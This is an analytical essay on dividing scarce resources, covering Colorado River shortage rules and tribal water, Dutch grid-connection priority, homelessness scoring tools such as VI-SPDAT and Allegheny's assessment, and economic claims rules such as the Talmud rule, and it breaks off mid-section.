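The tribes make a strong point that a demand schedule makes a tribe without a working canal look the same as a tribe that doesn't want to use more water. Removing the figures would not solve this, because other users could then come to depend on the water without anyone noticing. More usefully, the tribes ask that any figure for their unused water appear with the reason it is unused and their plans for it, which would add two columns to a register.

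### What the August 2026 decision fixed

The draft environmental impact statement received more than 18,000 comments, 785 of them unique, according to the Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). The final statement followed in July. In August the department adopted a framework for 2027 to 2036 and detailed guidelines for only the first two years.

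The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) models two ways of dividing a shortage. For 2027 and 2028, it uses a proposal from the Lower Basin states for shortages of up to 1.5 million acre-feet. From 2029, it assumes that cuts follow legal priority. The table applies both methods to a shortage of 1.5 million acre-feet and compares them with the actual guidelines. The figures in the priority column are calculated from the published percentages.

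| Cut in acre-feet | Modelled for 2027–28 | Modelled from 2029, by priority | 2027–28 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | 1,161,000 | 760,000, if the states sign an agreement |
| California | 440,000 | 0 | 440,000, on the same condition |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 89,000 | 50,000, on the same condition |
| Mexico | 250,000 | 250,000 | Decided separately under a treaty |

Allocating cuts by priority hurts Arizona. Western Water's *Colorado River Plan sets framework for post-2026 cuts* (2026) explains that rights created after 1968, which include much of the Central Arizona Project, must take cuts before California's older rights. In the model's priority version, California loses no water until the total shortage passes about 1.8 million acre-feet.

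The Department of the Interior adopted a ceiling of 3 million acre-feet on shortages in the three Lower Basin states. It also adopted a rule that shortages are divided under existing law unless the holders of water rights voluntarily agree otherwise. The department states that it is not adopting the shortage distributions in the model, so neither modelled split is binding.

The two-year rules in the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) are more specific. They cut the three states' water by a total of 1.25 million acre-feet a year. If all three sign an agreement, it determines how the cut is divided. Otherwise, the Secretary of the Interior divides the same total according to law. Arizona's cut therefore depends on whether there is an agreement, and it would be about 400,000 acre-feet larger under the model's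 version of priority.

The modelling assumptions are not binding, but they make some choices quicker than others. The bureau has already analysed the environmental effects of a certain range of operations, so officials can adopt rules within that range without a fresh analysis.

The tribes got part of what they wanted. The government can't impose pro-rata cuts under the framework unless the law allows them or rights holders agree. But the bureau's preferred option dropped the idea of storing unused water, and allows storage of tribal water only if a tribe had been consuming it and then saved it. The two-year guidelines similarly give water users credit for most kinds of conservation only if they would otherwise have used the water. Under this rule, an irrigation district can earn credit when it stops watering a field, but a tribe can't earn credit for water it never had the canals to use.

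The condition is reasonable because someone downstream is probably already using the water that a tribe leaves in the river, and crediting the tribe would take that water from them. But the rule favours claimants whose canals got built, and nobody presented it as a choice between them and the rest. The tribes had asked for storage agreements that paid them for unused water. The guidelines offer more limited help through a federal pool of up to 450,000 acre-feet in Lake Mead. Once the government has met its obligations under tribal water settlements, it can use the pool to make up to a quarter of certain tribal shortages good.

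### The Dutch queue for grid capacity

The Dutch electricity grid is congested, and organisations that want a new or larger connection join a waiting list. Grid operators used to connect them in the order they applied. Application dates are easy to check, but under this rule a hospital that applied late had to wait behind a warehouse that applied earlier.

The national regulator, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), replaced this with a ranking by social purpose, which officials wrote without AI. ACM based the first version on a European regulation about the security of gas supplies, and favoured activities such as defence, policing, acute health care, drinking water, housing and education.

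Several organisations appealed, including the passenger railway NS Reizigers. Parties argued that telecommunications, public transport, family doctors, data centres and waste management were also important to society. In March 2025 the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled that ACM had prepared its decision carelessly and had not given adequate reasons. According to Loyens & Loeff, the law firm that acted for the railway, one of ACM's main faults was relying on the gas regulation, which deals with how European countries help one another when gas runs short, a different problem from sharing a crowded electricity grid. The firm says ACM should also have considered other Dutch and European law and weighed all the relevant interests itself, including those of the parties it had left out.

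The law firm adds that the tribunal agreed with the appellants about the importance of these other functions, but the firm represented one of the appellants and was not a neutral source. The regulator, ACM, notes in *Giving priority to projects that contribute to major social objectives remains possible* that the tribunal confirmed ACM's power to set a ranking. ACM had to assess and justify its choice of parties better, but the ruling did not entitle every appellant to a place on the list.

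The old framework could remain in force until 1 January 2026 at the latest, when a new one took over. ACM now applies a stated test of whether a lack of extra capacity would seriously endanger national security, key public services or the functioning of Dutch society. The activity must also serve a major public interest in the Netherlands and have no realistic alternative elsewhere in the European Union. The new framework keeps the three categories from the first, with a longer list of activities.

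| Category | What it covers | Examples of activities added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion softeners | Projects that immediately free capacity on the grid, which operators connect first | |
| Security | Defence, police, emergency services | Hospitals, blood supply, customs, wastewater |
| Basic needs | Housing, education | Public transport, telecommunications, shared housing, gas storage |

ACM used the 106 responses to its draft to revise the framework, but it limited the additions because a list that covers too much would be ineffective. Each addition reduces the benefit of priority for those who already have it.

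Telecommunications and public transport gained priority, but ACM's announcement does not name data centres. The test may partly explain this, since a data centre in another EU country can often serve Dutch customers, while a Dutch railway has to run in the Netherlands. "Data centre" is also too broad an entry for a register of claims, because one building may hold hospital records, streamed films and the computers that train an AI model, which have very different claims to public priority. An applicant could give the regulator something more precise to judge by showing which services need to be in the country, how much power they use and how much of the remaining demand could pause at busy times.

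### Challenging an assumption and challenging a list

The Dutch appellants could see that they were not on the list and challenge it before a tribunal. An assumption in the Colorado model is harder to challenge. In the appendix on unused tribal water, the Bureau of Reclamation states repeatedly that the figures are for modelling only and express no legal position. This protects the tribes, because nobody can cite a demand schedule as proof that their rights have shrunk, but it also leaves them with little to appeal against. They can comment on a draft or go to court once the government cuts their water, but by then the schedule has influenced which options look attractive.

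Publication helped in both cases. The bureau released its schedules, its definitions and even a competing scenario, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. But the draft ran to about 1,600 pages, and while the Colorado River Indian Tribes had lawyers and consultants to read it, a claimant without them might never find the relevant table.

The Dutch tribunal's reasoning has no legal force over models, but it could usefully apply to them. ACM went wrong by borrowing criteria written for another purpose. The bureau likewise borrowed its Upper Basin schedules from a commission of states that compete with the tribes for the same river. The bureau may have had good reasons, but a tribunal like the Dutch one would expect it to explain why those schedules were suitable for estimating tribal demand, and to answer a tribe that disagreed.

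A written list of priorities can omit some that are applied in practice. Dutch grid operators had been reserving capacity for future small users, such as new homes, although this reserve was not part of the priority framework. Meanwhile, hospitals, schools and defence sites waited because they needed large connections. The Dutch regulator, ACM, concluded that the size of a connection is unrelated to its social value, and allowed the practice to continue only until 1 July 2026.

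## Measuring need: scoring people for scarce housing

The Dutch regulator ranks types of organisation, and an applicant can read the list to see where it ranks. American homelessness agencies have a harder job, because they rank individual people by how badly each one needs a home. Nobody can measure that directly, so agencies rely on proxies such as hospital visits or months spent on the street, and the choice of proxy strongly affects who gets a home.

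### How the waiting list works

The U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires communities that take its homelessness grants to run a "coordinated entry" system. Someone without a home visits an access point or meets an outreach worker and completes a standard assessment. Staff put high scorers on a waiting list and refer them to housing providers as places open up. Petry, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index … and Returns to Homelessness*, describe the two main kinds of housing. Permanent supportive housing comes with a permanent subsidy and intensive support, while rapid rehousing helps with the rent for a limited time. Staff usually refer low scorers to support services but not to housing.

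Housing programmes have far too few places. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, KCRHA's *Coordinated Entry System Performance Data* (2026) counts 6,763 newly assessed households in 2025 but only 1,170 enrolments, about one for every six households. The National Alliance to End Homelessness' *CEO Corner* (2026) reports that homeless programmes nationally have permanent units for 9.5% of the people who need them.

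HUD (2014) strongly encouraged communities to adopt a federal order of priority that favoured people with the most severe service needs. HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) cancelled that advice. Federal guidance from June 2026, set out in the Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *New HUD Guidance* (2026), keeps the coordinated entry requirement but lets communities set their own priorities to suit local needs. The local scoring method therefore matters more than it did before.

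### The VI-SPDAT interview

For years the most common method was a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. The version for single adults in OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015) consists mostly of yes-or-no questions and awards up to 17 points. A person gets one point for being 60 or older, another for sleeping outdoors, and another for four or more contacts in six months with emergency rooms, ambulances, hospital wards, crisis services, police or jails. A total of 0 to 3 leads to "no housing intervention", 4 to 7 to an assessment for rapid rehousing, and 8 or more to an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

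One-point scoring sets weights, even though it looks neutral. Someone with four contacts with emergency services gets the same single point as someone with forty. Serious heart disease earns one point for physical health, and so does a habit of avoiding help when ill. Someone who scores for physical health, substance use and mental health gets a fourth point for the combination, so the form favours people with several kinds of trouble over people with one very grave illness. Austin, Texas, has had a similar problem with its own assessments. ECHO's *2025 2026 Governance Roadmap Refresh* (2026) reports that people with high medical needs often do not score high enough to get housing.

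The makers wrote that the tool "does not make decisions; it informs decisions", and meant it as a quick screen before a fuller assessment. But many communities used the score to order the list. Petry and colleagues examined records from 16 communities between 2015 and 2018 and found that placements appeared to follow the score bands.

That matters more because the score is not always dependable. Petry and colleagues review a study by Brown and colleagues of 1,495 adults in one Midwestern community. The same person's score often changed between interviews or interviewers. High scorers there returned to homelessness a little more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 16 communities, people with higher scores did return more often, so the evidence that the score predicts returns to homelessness is mixed.

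The evidence on race is more consistent. In a study covered by the same review, Wilkey and colleagues found that people of colour in four communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington were 32% less likely than white people to receive a high score. Most parts of the questionnaire focused more on problems that white respondents reported more often, such as sleeping on the street and substance use. Another study found that white women regularly scored higher than Black women, although both groups had similarly raised odds of having experienced trauma.

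Interview scores also depend on how much a person will tell a stranger. People who distrust the interviewer may hide things that would earn them points, and others may learn which answers help. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which caseworkers who thought a score was too low sometimes assessed the client again to justify a placement. By December 2020, the makers of the VI-SPDAT had announced that they would phase it out.

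### Allegheny County's replacement, step by step

In August 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, replaced the interview with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which works mainly from records the government already holds. The county switched because former clients had said that the interview's long, detailed questions, which took 45 minutes there, risked reviving old traumas, and because a 2018 county analysis had found that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) explains how the new assessment produces a score.

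1. Three statistical models each estimate the chance of one event in the next twelve months: a jail stay, a psychiatric or other behavioural-health hospital admission paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and four or more emergency-room visits paid for by Medicaid. The models draw on county records of jail, courts, child welfare, health care and earlier homelessness, along with age, gender, household and neighbourhood data. They do not use race.
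2. Each model returns a risk score from 1 to 20.
3. The software groups each score into bins, adds the three results and converts the sum into deciles, which gives a single score from 1 to 10.
4. If the records are thin, a worker also conducts a short survey made from the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted risk. Workers must do this when the county has held a person's identity number for less than 90 days, when the person has recently arrived or has lived in the county only on and off, and when the person is fleeing domestic violence.
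5. The higher of the two scores counts.

Staff then check which programmes the person is eligible for and add their name to those programmes' waiting lists. Staff have little freedom to move anyone up or down.

The designers had to define need at every step. The right-hand column below is inferred from the design, not from data on who lost out.

| Design choice | What it treats as need | Whom it can miss |
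|---|---|---|
| Jail stay | Likely trouble with police and courts | People in danger who have little contact with the police |
| Medicaid-funded psychiatric admission | Illness that leads to a hospital bed | People who refuse a bed, cannot get one, or have no Medicaid cover |
| Four or more Medicaid-funded emergency visits | Repeated crises | Someone with three visits, or a very sick person who sees a regular doctor |
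| Twelve-month horizon | Harm that comes soon | Someone whose health is failing slowly |
| Adding the binned scores | Moderate risk of several events | Someone at extreme risk of only one |
| County records | A history of using public services | Newcomers and people who avoid services |
| The higher of two scores | Whichever method gives the more alarming result | People to whom nobody offers the survey |

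These proxies have advantages. Nobody has to describe their sex life or drug use to get a high score, and a skilled talker gains nothing. Jail and hospital stays are also serious harms in their own right. But they are harms that cost the county money and leave a record, unlike an assault that the victim never reports.

Taking the higher score is a sensible precaution, since an empty file is not evidence that a person is safe. It also makes a high result more likely for people who have both scores. If the two scores are unrelated and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, one score averages 5.5, while the higher of the two averages 7.15. The chance of a 9 or 10 rises from 20% to 36%. Allegheny's two scores were close to unrelated among the people who had both (correlation −0.02), although those people were not a random group.

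### What happened to the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults between January 2018 and March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the switch. They also ran the new models on the old cases to compare both scores for the same people. The correlation was only 0.218, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, so replacing the interview reordered the list a great deal.

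In the table, "enrolled" means that a housing provider took the person on. It does not mean that the person had moved in.

| | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score | 8.4 | 7.5 | | |
| Average new score (1–10) | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Took the fallback survey | | | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| Survey score decided the ranking | | | 20.7% | 8.0% |
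| Chronically homeless | 29.8% | 25.2% | 38.6% | 35.4% |
| Veterans | 7.8% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Enrolled | 17.6% | 14.5% | 23.3% | 19.5% |

Under the VI-SPDAT, Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to enrol, but Black clients tended to score lower and so enrolled at a lower rate. The new models removed the difference in scores, and enrolment began to follow the new scores. Yet the enrolment gap grew from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points, and white clients were about 20% more likely than Black clients to enrol in both periods.

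The fallback survey helps explain the gap in enrollment. White clients had thinner county records on average, so workers surveyed them about twice as often. Among surveyed clients, providers enrolled 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients. For everyone else, the rates calculated from the published percentages were roughly 21% and 20%. Most of the gap therefore arose among surveyed clients, although the survey was meant only to supplement the main model. Offering the survey to more Black clients might not have closed the gap, because Black clients who took it were enrolled less often than those who did not.

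Staff also applied eligibility rules after the scoring, so racial disparities could remain even if the scores were fair. Chronic homelessness, defined as long-term homelessness combined with a chronic health condition, can give a person priority for housing, and white clients met that definition more often. They also reported more disabilities, while Black clients were more often veterans.

Cheng and colleagues are cautious about what this evidence can prove. Only 399 people took the survey, and after adjustment for eligibility, demographics and time, the racial difference in that group was no longer statistically significant. The best estimate still put a Black client's odds of enrolment at about half those of a similar white client. The adjustment made the estimated difference much less certain but not much smaller. With so few cases, the study can't determine whether clients were treated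 unequally.

The pandemic also makes it unsafe to credit the software with the increase in enrolment after its launch. Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order reached the county in March 2020, five months before the new tool, and the county changed its programmes to reduce the number of people without housing. Enrolment rose for both groups during the order.

The team also declares its ties to the tool. One author led its development, another advised on its methods and a third had interned at the county. The county could comment on the manuscript but could not block it. To its credit, the team reported a main finding, that a gap persisted, which is unfavourable to the tool.

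### Greatest need or greatest benefit

All these scores rank people by how badly things may go for them. They don't estimate how much a home would help, and the people at greatest risk may not be the ones a home would help most.

The political theorist Jon Elster used "local justice" for the principles that particular institutions, such as transplant programmes and draft boards, develop for sharing out scarce goods and burdens. A hospital and a housing office may reasonably follow different principles. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, expresses three of them in terms of a person's welfare, $w$. An institution can choose the person with the lowest $w$ before the allocation, as homelessness agencies mostly do; the person with the highest $w$ after it, as selective schools often do; or the person whose $w$ would increase the most, as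 battlefield medics do.

Suppose one supportive flat is free and three people want it. The invented percentages show each person's chance of having a stable home a year from now.

| | Without the flat | With the flat | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Ben | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| Cora | 75% | 95% | 20 points |

Ana gets the flat if applicants are ranked by need, Ben if they are ranked by gain, and Cora if they are ranked by final outcome. The expected number of people with stable homes is 0.10 + 0.85 + 0.75 = 1.70 if Ben gets it, and 1.45 if Ana does. Ranking by gain therefore houses more people on average than ranking by need, but it leaves Ana, who is worst off, without the flat. Das notes that transplant programmes face the same choice and commonly put the sickest first, even where overall outcomes may suffer, because people find it harmful to live in a society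 that might abandon them.

Kube, Das and Fowler applied the benefit principle to homelessness services in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019). They used a statistical method that combines many small decision trees to estimate how households would have fared with different services. Cheng and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off in which adding fairness constraints can increase the rate at which households return to homelessness services.

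Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, because each household's record shows what happened under one service and never under the alternatives. Petry and colleagues found that people with scores of 8 or more who went into rapid rehousing returned to homelessness at three times the rate of those who went into permanent supportive housing. Some of that difference may reflect characteristics the score did not capture, because nobody assigned people to the two services at random. Das adds that a group which rarely received a service in the past leaves little data about how well that service works for its members. Allocating by estimated benefit could then leave the group out again.

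A risk score is based on more reliable data, but a benefit score is more relevant to a housing programme's goals. An agency could reasonably use need to decide who goes first and estimated benefit to match people to kinds of housing. It would be a mistake to describe a risk score as showing who will gain most.

### San Francisco's long redesign

San Francisco interviews people about their vulnerability, their barriers to housing and how long they have been homeless, then gives each person a score of up to 160. The San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing's *San Francisco Coordinated Entry Prioritization Memo* (2026) lists the score ranges that qualified for housing from 28 January 2026.

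| Group | Rapid rehousing | Permanent supportive housing |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | | 123–160 |
| Adults on county cash aid | | 90–122 in dedicated housing |
| Veterans | | 90–160 |
| Families | 90–114 | 115–160 |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 0–90 | 123–160 |

These numbers depend on supply as much as on need. The department sets them from the number of people in the system, the spread of their scores and the housing it expects to have. A veteran who scores 100 qualifies, while another adult with the same score and no county aid does not. The ranges for young people have a gap. A 20-year-old who scores 90 can get rapid rehousing, but one who scores between 91 and 122 qualifies for nothing. The rapid-rehousing range for this age group was previously 115 to 122, so when more places became available, the department shifted the places from relatively high scorers to low ones. People who had already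 qualified kept their status.

People who think their score is wrong cannot ask for a review themselves. They need a case manager, clinician or provider to ask for them.

The Frisc, a local news site, reported on Maria Zavala, whose seven-year-old daughter had several operations in 2025. Zavala said that her family's score fell even after she submitted letters from the hospital, and that the questionnaire covered her health and her husband's but not the children's. One family's account is not enough to tell how common such cases are, but the city could check whether the questionnaire leaves out children's health.

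The city has known about such problems since at least July 2022, when consultants reported on inequities in the system. A working group issued recommendations in January 2023, and implementation began that May. The scoring has changed slowly. In March 2025, after years of complaints, the city stopped asking adults aged 25 and over whether they had traded sex for a place to stay. According to the Local Homeless Coordinating Board's *Coordinated Entry Committee* (2026), the city has engaged the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the New Zealand group that developed Allegheny's tool, to help shorten the questionnaire, use more government records, capture medical vulnerability and test for equity. The *Coordinated Entry (CE) Recommendations Timeline* shows that the board was still waiting for the new questions in the summer of 2026 and wanted either the results or a new plan by its November meeting.

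Allegheny's experience suggests that if San Francisco relies more on records, it will need another method for people who have few of them. It should test the two methods together, along with the eligibility rules applied afterward.

The Coordinated Entry Redesign Implementation Committee's *Presentation for the LHCB* (2025) proposes priority for people with a connection to San Francisco and sets out five ways to define one. Counting the years someone has lived in the city favours long-term residents. Using the postcode of their last home could direct points to neighbourhoods where housing is least secure, but it ignores how long they lived there. A form could call either measure "local connection", though the two would put different people at the top of the list.

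Other places have chosen simpler or more open methods. Hennepin County, which contains Minneapolis, announced in Hennepin CoC's *June CES Scoop* that it would rank people by medical fragility first, then chronic homelessness, then months homeless. This order is easy to understand, but a small difference in medical fragility outweighs a huge difference in months homeless. In Alameda County, across the bay from San Francisco, people earn points for factors including a larger household, a very low income and a head of household under 25 or over 55, according to EveryOne Home's *Alameda County 2024-2025 Coordinated Entry System Evaluation* (2025). The county's housing and homelessness office also had consultants check more than 4,500 housing assessments for racial and other disparities. But few disability organisations took part in the wider evaluation, which limited what the evaluators could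 learn about access for disabled people.

Staff who handle intake in Toronto record what a client needs now and update the record as the client tells them more. The process does not try to predict anything. Moon and colleagues, who interviewed 31 staff and watched 21 at work, argue that the data change too often to be a reliable basis for predictive models. Los Angeles has revised its triage tool, and researchers have tried using language models to rank homeless clients.

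### Does ranking distract from the shortage?

Many campaigners object to scoring people at all. If there are homes for only a tenth of the people who need them, a better score only changes who goes without. San Francisco's Coalition on Homelessness has argued that the system should connect people with help instead of giving them a score that disqualifies them. The city offers people below the cut-off "problem solving", such as help with a deposit or a move to live with relatives. The Coalition's *A New Coordinated Entry* (2022) put the success rate of that help at 5.4%.

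Scores can also lead staff to present the effects of a housing shortage as a finding about the person. Santa Clara County's *VI-SPDAT* (2022) tells staff to explain to the lowest scorers that the assessment shows they have the skills to get back into housing with limited help, but a low score on a short questionnaire doesn't show that.

But if the score were abolished, someone would still have to rank people. San Francisco's working group recommended putting everyone on the waiting list automatically, which leaves open who on that list gets the next flat. *VI-SPDAT and Rapid Re-Housing Recommendations*, by the interview's maker, OrgCode Consulting, defends the interview as an improvement on first come, first served. That is a fair point, since a queue rewards people who hear about it early and can keep their place. Leaving the choice to caseworkers helps people whose caseworker is persuasive.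 A lottery avoids both problems but ignores need altogether. The Zavala family finally found a flat through a separate city lottery for affordable housing, but that lottery would not have helped an equally sick child whose number wasn't drawn.

The objection applies much more strongly to cut-offs that move with supply. If San Francisco loses half its vacancies, the department can raise the qualifying score until half as many people qualify. The waiting list will then look no worse, even though nobody's need has changed. The redesign committee has advised the city to phase out these flexible thresholds. With a fixed standard of need, the city could publish each year how many people met it and how many of them got a home. The difference would be the number of additional homes needed.

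## Choosing a rule for dividing too little among too many

Housing agencies have to rank people because a flat can go to only one household, but a water agency can give every claimant part of what they ask for and has to decide how much. Economists call this second task the claims problem, or the bankruptcy problem, because courts face it when a firm cannot pay its debts. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates its formal study to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, but traces the proportional rule to Aristotle and the equal-awards and equal-losses rules to the twelfth-century Jewish scholar Maimonides.

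### One shortage under six rules

In the invented river case, the town claims 40 units, the older community 60 and the irrigation district 80, but the river supplies only 100. The table shows how much each would receive under six rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Town | Community | Irrigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: the same fraction of every claim | 100/180, or 55.6% of each claim | 22.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
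| Equal awards: the same amount for everyone, but no more than they claim | 100/3, which is less than any claim | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Equal losses: the same cut for everyone, but no share below zero | 80/3 = 26.7 off each claim | 13.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| Talmud rule | Half of each claim (20, 30, 40), then the last 10 units to the irrigators, who are losing most | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Strict seniority, if the irrigators' right is oldest and the town's newest | 80 to the irrigators, then the remaining 20 to the community | 0 | 20 | 80 |
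| Random order: the average over all six possible orders of seniority | For the town, (40 + 40 + 40 + 20 + 0 + 0)/6 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |

The town would argue for equal awards, on the principle that everyone is equally entitled to water until their claim is met. The irrigators would argue for seniority, because they built their farms relying on an old right. Failing that, they would want equal losses, on the principle that everyone should make the same sacrifice.

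The community gets 33.3 units under four of the six rules because its claim equals the average claim. It has more to gain from arguing about whose right is oldest. If its own right were the oldest, strict seniority would give it all 60 units it claims and give the other 40 to the holder of the next-oldest right, leaving nothing for the third claimant.

The Talmud rule comes from an ancient puzzle about a man who dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to his three widows. The Talmud divides an estate of 100 equally, an estate of 200 into 50, 75 and 75, and an estate of 300 into 50, 100 and 150. These divisions seem to follow three different rules. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes some 1,500 years of literature on what the method could be, before Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler identified it in the 1980s.

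They connected it to another passage, about two people who claim the same garment. Each concedes whatever part they do not claim, and they split the rest equally. In the river case, the town and the community together receive 50 units under the Talmud rule. The town claims only 40 of those units, so it concedes 10 to the community. They split the other 40 equally, which leaves the town with 20 and the community with 30. The garment rule also matches the Talmud rule's division for the other two pairs, and no other rule agrees with the garment rule for every pair. The political scientist Marek Kaminski showed how to build glassware that would divide a liquid in the same way.

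A program that maximises a suitable objective function can also reproduce some of these rules, as the next section discusses. For example, leximin produces equal awards if we measure how well off people are by the water they receive.

### Claims that grow or split

The rules differ in how much they reward exaggeration. The table shows how much the irrigators would receive if they claimed 120 units instead of 80, and how much they would receive in total if they registered as two districts claiming 40 each.

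| Rule | One claim of 80 | One claim of 120 | Two claims of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 44.4 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| Equal awards | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Equal losses | 53.3 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| Talmud rule | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Strict seniority, irrigators oldest | 80.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 |

Exaggerating a claim gains the most under equal losses. Each claimant must then give up 40 units, so the town gets nothing. An agency can limit the effect of exaggeration by capping every claim at the total supply, since nobody could receive more than that. Under the proportional rule, a cap of 100 reduces the irrigators' share from 54.5 to 50. The cap makes no difference under equal awards or the Talmud rule, which already ignore any part of a claim above the supply.

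Under equal awards, the irrigators gain nothing by exaggerating in this table only because their honest claim was already above the common ceiling of 33.3. If the town needed only 20 units, it would receive 20 with an honest claim and 33.3 with its claim of 40.

Equal awards also rewards claimants for splitting their claims. The irrigators gain almost 17 units by filling in two forms instead of one. O'Neill proved that, given a few standard conditions, only the proportional rule removes any gain from merging or splitting. So when a system computes shares under equal awards, the way its register lists claimants affects how much they receive. A town of 50,000 people in a single row has the same ceiling as a ranch in the row below, and a programmer who lists farms individually instead of by district moves water to farming. An agency that wants equal shares should first decide, and publish, whether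 it means equal per person, per household or per organisation.

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) examines claims that are costly to prove. Agencies can deter lies by demanding evidence and fining cheats, but honest claimants must then pay for evidence too. If the evidence costs more than it brings in, they will claim less than they are due.

Let $t$ be the cost of supporting one unit of a true claim and $f$ the cost of one unit of a false claim. Let $g$ be the extra share that a claimant receives for claiming one more unit, which varies with the claims and the supply. Honesty is everyone's best policy exactly when

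$$t \le \text{the smallest possible } g \quad \text{and} \quad f \ge \text{the largest possible } g.$$

Equal awards does badly on this test. A claimant below the ceiling receives one more unit for each extra unit claimed, so $g$ is 1, and only a fine of at least one unit per false unit will stop a lie. Above the ceiling $g$ is 0, so any spending on proof is wasted. Zumer and colleagues show that equal awards and the proportional rule guarantee honesty only if proof is free and the fine is at least that large. The same is true of equal losses when there are three or more claimants.

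A relative of the Talmud rule gives each of $N$ claimants at least $1/N$ of their claim if there is enough water, and divides the rest to equalise losses as far as possible. With three claimants, it keeps everyone honest as long as proof costs no more than a third of a unit per unit claimed and lies cost at least two-thirds. No other rule in the broad class studied keeps claimants honest over a wider range of costs.

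But in the river case, this rule gives 13.3, 33.3 and 53.3, the same as equal losses. The town would get more under the proportional rule, so an agency that chose this rule to discourage lying would also favour large claimants. The model also assumes that the cost of proof rises in proportion to the size of the claim. In practice, a hydrologist's report may cost a village that claims 4 units nearly as much as a district that claims 80, so the village may not commission one.

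Zumer and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Ashlagi and colleagues. If nobody checks claims and everyone may claim up to the same limit without penalty, a wide range of rules, including all those in the first table except strict seniority, lead to equal shares. In the river case, the three claimants would each ask for 100 and get 33.3. Debating the rule is therefore of little use until the agency can check claims.

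### When the forecast falls in midseason

Suppose the agency announces in April how it will divide a forecast 100 units, then learns in July that only 80 will arrive. Staff can divide the 80 using the original claims, or they can treat the announced shares as the new claims and cut those. If a rule gives the same answer both ways, it satisfies what Thomson calls "composition down".

The proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules all have this property, but the Talmud rule does not. It gives 20, 30 and 30 when recalculated from the original claims, but 13.3, 23.3 and 43.3 when recalculated from the announced shares of 20, 30 and 50. A programmer's choice between these two starting points changes the irrigators' share by more than 13 units. An agency that uses the Talmud rule should choose the starting point before the season starts, while nobody knows which way the forecast will move.

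### Guaranteed minimums

Strict seniority and equal losses can each leave a town without drinking water. A guaranteed minimum prevents this. Thomson lists several that depend only on the claims and the supply. A claimant's "minimal right" is whatever would remain after everyone else had received their full claim. In the river case it is zero for all three claimants, because any two of the claims add up to at least the supply of 100. A more generous minimum gives each of three claimants a third of their claim, or a third of the supply if their claim exceeds it. In the river case, these minimums are 13.3, 20 and 26.7 units.

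These formulas don't account for how much water people need to drink, cook and wash, so an agency that cares about basic needs has to measure them separately. If it finds that households need 25 units in the town, 10 in the community and 5 on the farms, the proportional rule alone would give the town only 22.2 units.

There are two natural ways to add the guarantee. The agency can first hand out the 40 units for basic needs, subtract them from the claims, and divide the other 60 units in proportion to what is left of each claim. Or it can apply the proportional rule to all 100 units, raise the town's share to 25, and divide the remaining 75 between the other two.

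| | Town | Community | Irrigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, no guarantee | 22.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Basic needs first, then the proportional rule | 31.4 | 31.4 | 37.1 |
| Proportional rule, then a top-up to the minimum | 25.0 | 32.1 | 42.9 |

A policy could describe either method as "a guaranteed minimum of 25 units for the town", but their results differ by more than 6 units. The top-up treats the minimum as a safety net, while the other method treats it as a separate entitlement that does not count against the rest of the town's claim. Both methods fail in a severe drought. If only 30 units arrive and basic needs total 40, the agency also needs a rule for dividing the 30 units among those needs.

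### Combining several grounds for a claim

The rules above use only amounts and, for seniority, dates. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1966 that no single ground for a claim is enough. He listed seven "canons" of fair distribution: equality, need, productive contribution, effort, social usefulness, supply and demand, and ability or merit.

Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth turned this idea into a working method for software agents that share a common pool, which Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013) describe in detail in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*. The system ranks all the claimants on each ground and gives them points by rank, a voting method known as the Borda count. With three claimants, the first gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1. The system multiplies the points from each ground by that ground's weight and adds up each claimant's total. It then grants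 requests in full, starting with the claimant who has the most points, until the pool is empty.

The invented table below applies three of the grounds to the river.

| | Need | Contribution to upkeep | Years of membership | Total, equal weights | Total, need counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Community | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Irrigators | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

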